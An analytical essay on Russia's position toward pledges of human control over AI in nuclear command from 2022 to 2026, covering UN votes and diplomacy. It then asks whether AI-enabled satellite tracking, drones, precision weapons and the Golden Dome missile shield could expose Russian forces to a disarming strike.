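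The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear powers. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the pledge demanding, because it covers the work of warning centres as well as the decision itself. The three governments can still use software in those centres, but a person has to remain involved in the critical work.

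In February 2023 the US State Department published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The first version repeated the pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but the revised version, which other governments endorsed from that November, left it out. Russia could therefore have endorsed the final declaration without promising anything about nuclear weapons, so its refusal is poor evidence of its views on human control of them.

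In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, tried to widen the nuclear pledge. According to the Moscow newspaper Kommersant's *Нельзя доверять интеллекту* ("Intelligence Cannot Be Trusted", 2024), he called on all five NPT nuclear powers to agree that AI would not control nuclear weapons. The five powers never began serious talks.

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding was oral, and each government published its own account. The American account adds that both leaders wanted to study the risks of military AI carefully and develop it responsibly. The passage Kommersant quotes from the Chinese account also calls for international cooperation on AI for the good of all. Sullivan said the two countries had never before made a statement linking AI with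 nuclear doctrine.

The Lima formula is narrower than the 2022 one because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it. A government could honour it while letting software do nearly all the work of identifying an attack.

### Why Russia stayed out

Kommersant attributes the failure of Sullivan's proposal partly to the confrontation over Ukraine and partly to Western attempts to restrict Russian and Chinese technology. Russia had already broken off arms control talks with Washington, saying the United States was pursuing a hostile course and ignoring Russian interests.

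This is a plausible explanation, but China's behaviour shows that such a quarrel need not prevent cooperation on AI. Beijing suspended arms control consultations with Washington in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but made an exception for AI four months later. Moscow could have done the same. It wasn't opposed to agreements on AI in principle, either. Vladimir Putin compared AI with nuclear energy, which has great benefits but has also produced the bomb, and said that countries would have to agree on how to reduce the risks.

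Distrust between Moscow and Washington over AI also predates Sullivan's proposal. Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto examined it in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability*, published in April 2023. They started from the constructivist idea that a technology's effect depends partly on what governments believe about it and about each other's intentions. They collected American statements from the websites of the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies. They took their Russian material, which they translated themselves, from the websites of the president, the government and the Defence Ministry, and from keyword searches of the news agencies RIA Novosti, TASS and Interfax.

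They concluded that official statements on both sides fed a cycle of misperception. They thought confidence-building measures could help break the cycle, but the invasion of Ukraine made this unlikely. In that atmosphere, Russian officials could easily take an American proposal for restraint as an attempt to hold Russia back.

The comparison is limited because the American material covers three more years than the Russian, and news agencies may favour striking remarks over routine policy documents. Nadibaidze and Miotto studied officials' public statements, which may differ from what the officials believed. They finished their article before Sullivan's appeal and the Lima meeting, so it can explain only the background to Russia's refusal.

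### What Russia says about its own weapons

On 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, Putin signed a decree whose item 20 leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The 2020 version did the same, so the clause is unlikely to be a response to Biden and Xi, or to AI. It doesn't address whether a machine might one day exercise that authority for him, although the simplest reading rules this out.

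Kommersant's *МИД: на фоне развития технологий РФ сохраняет человеческий контроль над ядерным оружием* ("Foreign Ministry: Russia Keeps Human Control over Nuclear Weapons as Technology Develops", 2026) quotes the national report that Russia's Foreign Ministry prepared for the 2026 NPT review conference. The ministry wrote that Russia ensures the "defining involvement and judgement" of people in nuclear matters at all times, including strict control by the top political and military leadership. It called this approach an "immutable constant" in the face of technological progress.

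This is firmer than Karakayev's 2024 remark that replacing humans was "currently inappropriate", because a constant would still hold as the technology improves. It is also broader than the decree, because "involvement and judgement" could apply to the officers who check a warning as well as to the president. The phrase is close to the language of the 2022 Western pledge.

But the ministry does not specify which tasks need human judgement, and "defining" involvement may mean only that a person makes the final decision. The passage also describes Russia's current practice without committing Russia to continue it. Moscow still considers new agreements premature, according to Kommersant, and wants governments to first work out how existing international law applies to weapons that use AI.

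### "Rather cynical"

Stefanovich made the sharpest Russian criticism of the pledges in his 2025 article. He accuses the United States of trying to impose its views on "meaningful human control" of AI, above all in nuclear command, and of ignoring how extremely sensitive this field is. He calls the American position "rather cynical" because the United States openly wants AI in its nuclear forces and hires private companies to introduce it.

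Stefanovich has two main examples. In October 2024 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, said that AI would enhance nuclear command and control. The following month the defence company Anduril won a $99.7 million contract to upgrade a Space Force network. Its Lattice software is to exchange and process data from military satellites autonomously, including early-warning data. Stefanovich acknowledges that China has supported the American formula to some extent, which makes it harder to present the idea as purely American.

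His best argument may be in a footnote, where he says that people often approve what an AI-assisted system suggests and cites Lavender, software that Israel used to designate targets in Gaza. He raised the same worry in 2019, and a rule requiring a human decision does not remove it.

Romashkina and Stefanovich describe a similar Israeli system, The Gospel, which by various accounts identifies between 3,000 and 15,000 targets a month, or roughly 100 to 500 a day. The commander on duty reviews them and decides whether to strike. At 500 a day, an officer working around the clock would have less than three minutes for each target. A president would face a single nuclear decision, but he too would be short of time.

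Stefanovich was milder when he returned to the subject in his 2026 chapter with Romashkina. They write that, in their opinion, the Biden administration's initiatives did not take into account every aspect and possible consequence of AI in the nuclear and missile field. They do not repeat the accusation of cynicism, and the administration they criticize had already left office. They also note that China had supported the general idea of human control but had not published a detailed position on AI and strategic stability.

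### How well the objections hold up

Sensitivity is a good reason to keep details secret, because a government can hardly explain how far its officers may question the software without revealing something about how its warning system works. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to promise that a person will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, because Russia says this in a published decree.

The objection is stronger when a pledge covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Russia signed the 2022 formula, other governments could reasonably ask what software does in its early-warning system. They could also ask about Perimeter, which in Topychkanov's account begins the retaliation if nobody answers its request. That would be hard to reconcile with a promise to keep people involved in carrying out a nuclear decision, although Russia could reply that officials had approved the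 retaliation when they switched the system on. Neither Stefanovich nor the Foreign Ministry gives Perimeter as a reason for not joining the pledge.

The facts behind the charge of cynicism are accurate, and American interest in AI has grown since Stefanovich wrote. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the current head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data.

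These facts do not show that the United States has broken its promise, because none of the pledges forbids using AI to analyze data. Russia's missile forces are also developing decision-support systems while their commander insists that humans make the decisions, so a charge of cynicism would apply equally to Russia. Critics could more fairly complain that the United States gets diplomatic credit for giving up something it never wanted.

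Kimball's case for human control partly supports that complaint. He warns that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of both a nuclear decision and the plans behind it. A pledge limited to the final decision, like the one in Lima, would do little about this danger. But Kimball's warning supports a more demanding pledge, which Stefanovich's objection about sensitivity weighs against.

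Even a modest pledge has some value, because a government that has made a public promise will find it harder to change its policy quietly when a general decides that the technology is ready. If Russia already does what the pledge requires, joining would change little now, but Russia would lose some freedom later and would have to accept wording that others had written.

Stefanovich seems to mind that last point most. But later in the same article he recommends that countries voluntarily state what they consider acceptable in using new technologies. He cites the American initiative on responsible military AI as an example, and thinks such statements "may be good enough as first steps". By his standard, the Foreign Ministry's statement of March 2026 and the Western one of 2022 were both reasonable steps.

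Romashkina and Stefanovich expect AI to strengthen strategic stability only if countries accept international oversight, or at least cooperate to understand AI's effect on nuclear forces. This condition is harder to reconcile with Russia's refusal. They add that discussion among experts suffers because governments have not formalised their positions. A pledge would be one way for a government to do so.

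### Russia's vote in the United Nations

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly by drafting the Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution's first demand, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is that states maintain human control and oversight over these systems until they have eliminated all nuclear weapons. The table compares this demand with the earlier promises and with Russia's own statements.

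| Statement | Information before the decision | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement | Human control and involvement | Human control and involvement |
| United States and China, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Russian decree, item 20, 2024 | Not covered | The president decides | Not covered |
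| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight, if early warning counts as part of the command system | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Possibly covered by "involvement and judgement" | Strict control by the top leadership | Possibly covered by "involvement and judgement" |

The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions and without the support of any of the nine nuclear-armed states. Russia again voted against it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI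 Nuclear Nexus*, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The day before the committee acted, a Russian diplomat explained why Russia would vote against the resolution, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He considered it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability. He argued that states with nuclear weapons should lead the discussion because the issues are extremely sensitive. He also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what AI is or what human control means. Without common definitions, he said, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He urged other delegations to vote no as well.

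The complaint about definitions has some merit, and some of the resolution's supporters shared it. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate regretted that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons specifically. Switzerland abstained on one paragraph because the wording seemed to confuse ordinary digital risks, such as malfunction and intrusion, with risks specific to AI, and to imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. That paragraph received only 94 votes in the committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

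Yet Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole. So did Australia, which wanted more about the benefits of AI, and Egypt, which thought Mexico had weakened the text too much to win over the nuclear powers. Japan, which had doubts about the balance between risks and opportunities, abstained. Vague wording can justify an abstention, but it does not explain why Russia voted against the resolution and campaigned for others to do the same. The resolution would not have bound Russia to a disputed definition, and Mexico had told the committee that the text created no new process and cost nothing.

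The text may also have annoyed Moscow because a vote in favour would have meant praising promises that Russia had declined to make. The preamble supported the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States, as the Australian delegate pointed out. Russia was the only NPT nuclear power not listed.

The three governments that had made the broadest promise of human control voted against the resolution as Russia did, so Russia's vote does not show that it rejects such control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's desire to win a race for dominance in AI. The American delegation had objected that a second resolution, on military AI in general, was a step towards a global regime with centralised control of the technology. Russia was one of five states that voted against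 the second resolution.

### The argument over who sets the standard

Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior Foreign Ministry official for arms control, gave a fuller account of Russia's position on military AI at the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2026. He called human control an important means of complying with international law, but insisted that each state should choose its forms and methods. He saw no convincing reason for new limits on weapons that use AI. He also described international summits on responsible military AI as destructive, saying that a narrow circle of states works out standards there and then offers them to others as finished solutions. The hosts had not invited Russia to the first of these summits, in The Hague, where the United States presented its 2023 declaration.

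Vorontsov demanded a forum open to all states for military AI in general, whereas Russia, in explaining its UN vote, wanted nuclear AI discussed mainly among the states that have nuclear weapons. Despite this difference, both approaches could let Moscow block wording it disliked. Vorontsov favoured the Disarmament Commission partly because it works by consensus, which he said guarantees that members' interests count. Russia could also refuse wording in a negotiation among nuclear powers. It cannot do so in the General Assembly, where the majority adopted Mexico's text without Russia's support.

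Another part of Vorontsov's speech is harder to reconcile with the previous month's report, in which the Foreign Ministry called human judgement a constant in nuclear matters. He argued that weapons with AI could perform better than a human operator and reduce mistakes caused by the operator's mental and physical state or moral and religious attitudes. He was talking about weapons in general, and a state can reasonably want machines to aim shells and people to decide on nuclear war. But the argument for human control also depends on the operator's state of mind, as the outcome did with Petrov in 1983.

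### Russia and the talks of September and November 2026

The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel to handle AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Kremlin's main comment that month concerned a different proposal, Donald Trump's call for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. According to Kommersant, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said such talks should have resumed "yesterday" but would be long and detailed. He added that China still saw no reason to take part because its arsenal was much smaller.

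Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, the *South China Morning Post* reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command. Fakti.bg's *Китай, Русия и САЩ обсъждат AI ограничения за ядрените арсенали* ("China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Limits for Nuclear Arsenals"), a Bulgarian summary of that reporting, describes Moscow as the more cautious party because formal limits on command systems might restrict its military freedom of action. Peskov said only that a wide range of issues could be discussed. The explanation for Russian caution is therefore secondhand, though it is consistent with Vorontsov's wish to let each state choose its own methods of control.

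A Russian outlet also covered the proposal without hostility. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* warned that AI could push leaders into premature decisions in a crisis. It added, citing the Arms Control Association, that the five NPT nuclear powers were already holding closed consultations on AI and nuclear risk. If so, Russia had the kind of forum it had asked for at the United Nations.

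Putin, Trump and Xi met on 19 November and issued a short declaration with four points. According to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), from the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, in the point on nuclear weapons they rejected nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but gave no specific measures. The article mentions no commitment on AI.

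Trump and Xi apparently agreed to limits that cover far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This is weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. It also rests on Bessent's word, since neither government included it in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

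The clearest Russian response came on 20 November from Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, who was responding to the three-way declaration, not to Bessent. According to RTVE, he accepted that the summit could start a dialogue on nuclear risks but saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon, let alone to discuss their format. He said any agreement would have to cover every factor that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies.

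Under Ryabkov's condition, AI could be part of a future bargain, but a separate pledge on human control is less likely in the meantime. Russia's diplomat had made the same connection at the United Nations a year earlier. Linking the issues is reasonable if AI could shift the nuclear balance, because Moscow would not want to settle AI while missile defence and precision weapons remained unresolved. But a promise that a person will decide on nuclear use doesn't depend on how many interceptors the other side has, and Russia says it keeps to that principle regardless.

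Other Russian commentary on the summit paid more attention to New START, which had expired in February. In Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), the military analyst Igor Korotchenko blamed the United States for refusing to extend the treaty and worried that Washington might put precision weapons in space. He wanted a successor treaty with mutual inspections and did not mention AI.

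## Whether AI could expose Russia's nuclear forces to a disarming strike, 2022–2026

Ryabkov's refusal to discuss AI apart from missile defence and precision weapons makes most sense if all three could work together in a first strike. AI would find the missiles, fast precision weapons would destroy most of them, and missile defences would stop the rest. In their chapter of *Strategic Review 2025*, Romashkina and Stefanovich write that the greatest strategic threat from AI may be its use in real-time reconnaissance and targeting. But they do not think finding the launchers would be enough for a disarming strike.

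### Finding a launcher and reaching it in time

The Soviet Union put missiles on trucks because an attacker can aim at a silo years in advance. Alexander Yermakov, an IMEMO researcher, explained in about 2022 why this worked and why it may soon stop working. He wrote that American satellites could already see the trucks in Soviet times, but the satellites were few and each covered only narrow strips of a huge country. Processing the pictures took so long that a launcher's position was hours old by the time anyone could use it. The crews also knew when a satellite would pass.

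Since then the satellites have become far more numerous, though not much sharper. One American company, Planet Labs, had over 200 of them, most with a resolution of about three metres per pixel. A launcher truck 20 metres long would be about seven pixels long in such a picture. There would be too many pictures for analysts to search them all, but machine learning might be able to. Yermakov thought the 2020s would probably be the last decade in which the United States could not continuously follow an opponent's missile trucks.

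That forecast depends on what the satellites can see as well as how many there are. The commercial ones he lists take ordinary photographs, which cloud and darkness spoil, and Russian launchers can hide under forest. Military satellites may do better, but outsiders know little about them. Petrova's *The Impact of the Technological Factor in the Space Sphere* (2025) describes how the American armed forces and private companies are building huge satellite constellations to follow events in real time. She warns that, because of secrecy, any assessment of the trend can only be probable. The concern also appears in American research. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the research institute FPRI, described a growing ability to destroy such missiles.

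Romashkina and Stefanovich add that tracking would be truly destabilising only if combined with weapons that can quickly reach the most remote places where any part of Russia's nuclear forces is based or patrols. A simple calculation supports them. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the satellite detected it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile takes six minutes, the area shrinks to about 50 square kilometres.

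Besides relying on speed, an attacker can use a weapon that receives new coordinates in flight or searches for the target itself, so it does not have to cover the whole area. Yermakov thinks hypersonic missiles with this ability have already undermined the old tactic of driving away from the garrison when an attack seems near. The key factor is how old the attacker's information is when the weapon arrives.

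Distance still protects some of the launchers. The preface to *Strategic Review 2025* describes American preparations to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Germany and the Philippines, and notes that Russia gave up its own moratorium on such weapons in August 2025. Missiles in Germany could quickly reach command centres in western Russia, but the missile units near Irkutsk are more than 5,500 kilometres away, beyond the usual maximum range of such missiles. Russia also always has some missile submarines at sea, and satellites cannot follow them while they are submerged.

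### Drones close to the target

An attacker can also save time by starting close to the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in six minutes, much less time than a missile needs to cross an ocean. In June 2025 Ukraine launched a large attack on Russia's long-range bomber bases, and Israel struck missile and nuclear facilities in Iran. Romashkina and Stefanovich conclude from both cases that remotely controlled weapons, including ones activated near their targets, could be used in a disarming strike.

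They also consider it theoretically possible for a hypersonic missile to carry loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack. This is close to the weapon that Vokin and Makarov recommended to Russia in 2020 as a substitute for nuclear weapons. Russian planners would view an American version very differently, and no promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would cover it, because it would not need a nuclear warhead.

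The attacks of 2025 did not test whether AI could help track mobile launchers, the part of the argument that depends most on AI, because the bombers stood on airfields and the Iranian nuclear facilities could not move. It is also unclear how much AI the Ukrainian drones used. Romashkina and Stefanovich describe remote control, whereas Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, in a June 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, count the operation among several Ukrainian strikes with AI-enabled drones. If pilots steered the drones most of the way, the attack depended more on getting weapons close to the bases than on software.

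However, AI could make the next attack harder to stop. Romashkina and Stefanovich describe Skynode S, a small computer that companies and governments in the United States, Europe and Ukraine developed for Ukrainian drones. It lets a drone recognise its target by camera after jamming has cut off satellite navigation and the radio link. Swarms could also increase the number of drones in an attack. Each drone in a swarm follows simple rules and shares information with the others, so the group can continue after losing some members. The American military tested a swarm of 103 small drones in 2016.

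Losing bombers would also weaken Russia's retaliation less than losing missiles would, according to Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general who headed the Defence Ministry's main institute for research on nuclear forces until 2001. He argues in *Clear the Nuclear Landscape of Impediments to Weapons Control* (2021) that ballistic missiles on land and at sea decide a nuclear exchange, because cruise missiles from bombers would arrive after the main explosions.

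Ukraine has also hit early-warning radars, and those strikes may matter more than the ones on bombers. A state that fears losing its launchers can launch its missiles on warning of an attack, but only while its radars and satellites work. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect the drone attacks to Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024, which explicitly includes drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could lead to a nuclear response.

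Even so, they expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy silo fields, several airbases and submarines at roughly the same time. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are easier targets. A few dozen drones cannot disarm Russia, so the more immediate danger is that a government mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a disarming strike, as Kozyulin warned in 2018.

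### How AI could help the forces survive

Romashkina and Stefanovich balance their warning by describing several ways AI could make a disarming strike less likely to succeed. It could combine intelligence from every available source to reveal preparations that an attacker hoped to hide. Software could plan patrols that avoid known threats for launchers, aircraft and submarines, and for the vehicles and ships that supply them. They also expect AI to make the delivery of launch orders more reliable, which would keep the surviving missiles usable.

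Software should be best at detecting preparations for a large conventional campaign, in which the attacker has to move ships, aircraft and fuel. It is less promising against the kind of attack that worries the Russian experts, because a handful of people and vehicles leave few traces to find. Ukraine prepared its operation without Russia stopping it. Better intelligence would also produce more alarms in peacetime, some of them false.

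Route-planning software has a different weakness. If it always chooses the safest road, an enemy with the same satellite pictures can work out which road that is. The software would have to choose partly at random and sometimes send a launcher along a worse route. Otherwise, one program could make every launcher in the country predictable.

Yermakov discusses remedies that don't need AI. Crews can hide a launcher with aerosols, lasers such as Russia's Peresvet can blind a satellite's camera, and in a war Russia could shoot satellites down. But he fears that Russia would spend ever more on protecting mobile missiles and forget that mobility was only a means of helping them survive. He sees two alternatives.

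One option is to give up the big missile trucks and rely on silos. Silo locations are already known, so better satellite tracking with AI makes no difference to them. An attacker needs a direct or near-direct hit, defenders can place jammers and short-range interceptors around a silo, and nearly all silo missiles are ready to launch at any time. Yermakov also counts launch speed as an advantage, but using it would mean launching on warning. Moving missiles into silos would therefore make Russia more dependent on the software in its own warning centres.

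The Sarmat, Russia's next heavy silo missile, is also years late. Russia planned to introduce the missile in 2018, but the test it announced on 12 May 2026 was the first known success since April 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026).

The other alternative is a different kind of mobile missile. In the 1980s the United States designed the Midgetman, which weighed only 13.6 tonnes, compared with about 46 for Russia's Yars. Its armoured truck could press itself into the ground and survive a medium-sized nuclear explosion 1 to 1.5 kilometres away. If the trucks had 15 minutes' warning, an attacker would have needed eight half-megaton warheads to destroy each one. The Soviet equivalent, the Courier, was at first meant to travel on public roads inside an ordinary cargo container. Image-recognition software would have great trouble picking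 out such a truck, but hiding missiles this way would turn civilian roads and lorries into nuclear targets.

### Avangard, Poseidon and Burevestnik

A missile that survives on the ground still has to get through the enemy's defences. Romashkina and Stefanovich expect AI in onboard control systems to help with this, and they name three Russian weapons that may use it. Avangard is a glider that separates from a ballistic missile and manoeuvres at hypersonic speed, Poseidon is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed drone, and Burevestnik is a cruise missile whose reactor gives it, in principle, unlimited range. Romashkina and Stefanovich do not describe what the software in any of these weapons does.

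Better guidance doesn't help a weapon that an attacker destroys before launch. Avangard, for example, is based in silos, where American inspectors examined it under the New START treaty. These weapons are meant to get past missile defences, so the case for them depends on whether existing missiles can already do that.

In *Who wants a nuclear apocalypse today?* (2020), Dvorkin imagined a world without treaty limits in which the United States put three warheads on each Minuteman missile instead of one, and eight or twelve on each Trident instead of four. Russia could not match this increase, but he estimated that it could still deliver 300 to 400 warheads to American territory in retaliation, and that neither missile defence nor a strike with conventional precision weapons would change that much. He considers such retaliation more than enough to remove any reason for attacking first.

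Dvorkin therefore sees no task for Poseidon. Russia planned to put 32 of them on four submarines, with aircraft carriers, naval bases and coastal facilities as possible targets. Russia might use them against carriers in a large conventional war, but he argues that neither side has a reason to start one. In a nuclear war, he argues, retaliation has to follow soon after the first strike, and existing missiles can already do that. He can imagine Poseidon only as a last deterrent if the United States built a shield able to stop everything else. Such a shield would take decades, and by then Poseidon would be out of date. He recommends freezing the project if it stands in the way of a new treaty.

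His objection about timing is not very strong. A day's delay is little comfort to an attacker who expects to lose his ports, and a weapon that travels under water avoids missile defence altogether. A better objection is that all 32 Poseidons would depend on four submarines. Until the crews launched the weapons, an enemy would have to find only those four vessels, which would be obvious targets for the autonomous sea drones that Karasev worried about.

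Dvorkin is also critical of Burevestnik. He notes that even cruise missiles with much shorter flight times are less reliable than ballistic missiles, and he thinks the experience of building small reactors might be more useful outside the military.

He also warns that the United States would respond, as it did after the Soviet Union kept deploying Pioneer missiles in the 1970s and 1980s because it believed it had the advantage. The Americans put Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe. These could reach Soviet territory, while the Pioneers could not reach America. Under the treaty that followed, Moscow had to destroy twice as many missiles and three times as many warheads as Washington.

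Russia has continued with Poseidon anyway and has rolled out another submarine associated with it, the Khabarovsk. Asia Times describes the weapon as compensation for Russia's perceived vulnerability to a first strike. It also cites the military analyst Maxim Starchak, who wrote about Poseidon for Carnegie Politika in January 2026. He warns that Poseidon tests could keep the United States on constant alert because Russia has no duty to announce them.

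### AI and the Golden Dome

In 2020 Dvorkin thought that Russia's arms industry used American plans for a large missile shield mainly to frighten the government into spending more. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered such a shield to protect against missiles from any adversary, including great powers, with interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning.

Romashkina and Stefanovich report plans for an "AI echelon" that would sit above all the other layers of the system and coordinate its sensors, launchers and interceptors. It would have to deal with a mass attack by weapons that fly at different heights and speeds and come from different directions. Software would identify the weapons, decide which to shoot at first and assign an interceptor to each, changing the plan as the attack develops. Private companies are to supply much of the software.

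In the same book, Yermakov (spelled Ermakov there) doubts that the project can protect the United States from Russia. In 1996 the Clinton administration planned to build up to 250 ground-based interceptors to stop about 20 missiles carrying simple countermeasures. Yermakov writes that there were probably about 60 interceptors in Alaska by the summer of 2025. Even if AI chose targets so well that every interceptor hit a different warhead, 60 interceptors could stop only 60 warheads.

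The orbital layer is meant to overcome that limit, but satellites keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile rises. Yermakov estimates that stopping several missiles launched together from one area would take thousands of satellites. Orbits suited to intercepting missiles from China or North Korea would pass over only the south of Russia, and polar orbits would spread the interceptors thinly over the whole planet. Satellites also fall out of orbit, and Starlink, the largest constellation, loses between 30 and 100 a month.

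He expects no more than tests of early space interceptors during Trump's term, and he thinks a later president could change or cancel the programme. His 2025 history of American missile defence, written with Alexander Savelyev, is titled *Sisyphean Shield*. American critics have reached similar conclusions. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) put the number of interceptors at several thousand to tens of thousands, depending on the threat, and consider effective countermeasures well within the reach of Russia and China.

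Yermakov suspects that the American military has the more modest aims of protecting reliably against a small attack by a country like North Korea and preserving America's own ability to retaliate. Even a defence that stops only some missiles can serve the second aim, because an attacker who wants to destroy a particular silo must be sure of hitting it, and can't just fire many missiles and hope that some get through, as he could against a city. If that is the aim, the shield would make a Russian first strike less attractive without taking away Russia's ability to retaliate. That would improve strategic stability in the narrow sense.

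Other Russian specialists are more alarmed. *The Dome* (2026), an article in IMEMO's journal, treats Golden Dome as a complete refusal to accept that offensive and defensive strategic weapons are linked. The announcement of IMEMO's *Roundtable "Trump's 'Golden Dome'"* (2026), held in June, warned that the plan could threaten strategic stability and raise the risk of nuclear war.

Yermakov's argument does not remove the basis for alarm. He says Russia could overload the orbital interceptors with a massive salvo, but it might not be able to fire one after a disarming strike. Few missiles might survive, and damaged communications might force Russia to launch them one by one. The interceptors might then be much more effective than they would be against an intact force.

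### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how these effects combine. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers. The chance that an attacker finds and destroys any given launcher is the probability of finding it multiplied by the probability of destroying it once found. The expected number of survivors is 100 multiplied by one minus that chance.

| Situation | Chance of finding a launcher | Chance of destroying it once found | Chance of both | Survivors out of 100 |
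|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 20% | 10% | 2% | 98 |
| Only the defender uses AI | 10% | 10% | 1% | 99 |
| Only the attacker uses AI, with slow weapons | 80% | 10% | 8% | 92 |
| Only the attacker uses AI, with fast weapons | 80% | 75% | 60% | 40 |
| Both use AI, and the attacker has fast weapons | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80 |

Much better tracking by the attacker makes the defender lose only six more launchers if the attacker's weapons are slow, but 58 more if they are fast. Romashkina and Stefanovich make the same point about flight time. The defender's own AI saves only one launcher before the attacker improves, but 40 afterwards. A government therefore has little reason to hurry until it believes the other side is ahead, and by then it may already be in the dangerous situation shown in the fourth row.

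Missile defence makes the differences larger. Suppose each missile carries three warheads, orbital interceptors stop half of the missiles, and ground-based interceptors then stop 60 warheads. In that case, 87 warheads get through if 98 launchers survive, 60 if 80 survive, and none if only 40 survive.

No real attacker could count on that result, because the 40 is an average, the shield in the example works perfectly within its limits, and the calculation leaves out silos and submarines. Complete success through tracking alone is also very hard. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers should expect five to survive, and would have about a 0.6% chance of destroying them all.

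This last figure assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, and AI could make that assumption false. A flaw in the defender's route planner might expose all the launchers at once, or one decoy that fooled the attacker's software could save them all. The attacker would learn which had happened only after the strike.

### Can a technology be destabilising in itself?

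The example above fits Stefanovich's 2025 thesis that a new technology's effect depends on how states use it and how others respond, since the effect of the same tracking software ranges from minor to catastrophic between rows.

A satellite that can follow Russian launchers helps the United States attack them, but it could also calm a crisis, as Kokoshin hoped, by showing that the launchers had not left their bases. In 2021, Savelyev and Alexandria's experts named precision and space weapons more often than any others. AI makes these weapons more dangerous to launchers when it connects the weapons, though good decoys reduce the danger.

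Stefanovich also calls the perceived scale of a threat crucial, and perception can matter even when the technology does not work. He recalls that American missile defence led Russia to develop new delivery vehicles, which Washington then used to justify new nuclear weapons of its own. Dvorkin estimates that the defences could hardly have affected Russia's retaliation. Stefanovich writes in *The Indispensable Link* that a perceived imbalance between offence and defence has often mattered much more in arms races than what the weapons could do. The Golden Dome could also prompt new weapons on both sides, even if it could not intercept Russian missiles.

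But the thesis is easy to defend partly because it rules out so little. Almost anything has a conceivable stabilising use, but that does not make the use likely. Some uses of AI are clearly more likely to stabilise or to destabilise. A system that keeps a president in contact with his surviving submarines mostly helps him to retaliate and, like Perimeter in Yarynich's account, gives him a reason to wait. Software that sends a launcher's position to a missile already in flight mostly helps somebody to strike first. Either could have the opposite effect in unusual circumstances, but a planner who treated them as equally ambiguous would be ignoring useful information.

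Stefanovich is right that states usually develop countermeasures, but designing, building and deploying a new mobile launcher takes years. A state that already has the satellites and weapons can install better tracking software much sooner, so a crisis could occur before countermeasures restore stability.

Stefanovich is not always neutral. In the same article he judges that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far had more of a stabilising effect, but he lists a possible large increase in American hypersonic weapons among the threats to stable relations. Both judgments fit his thesis if Russia needs such weapons to get through a missile shield and the United States could use them to destroy launchers. But an American planner could make the same argument in reverse, saying that the Golden Dome protects American silos and that Avangard is a way around it.

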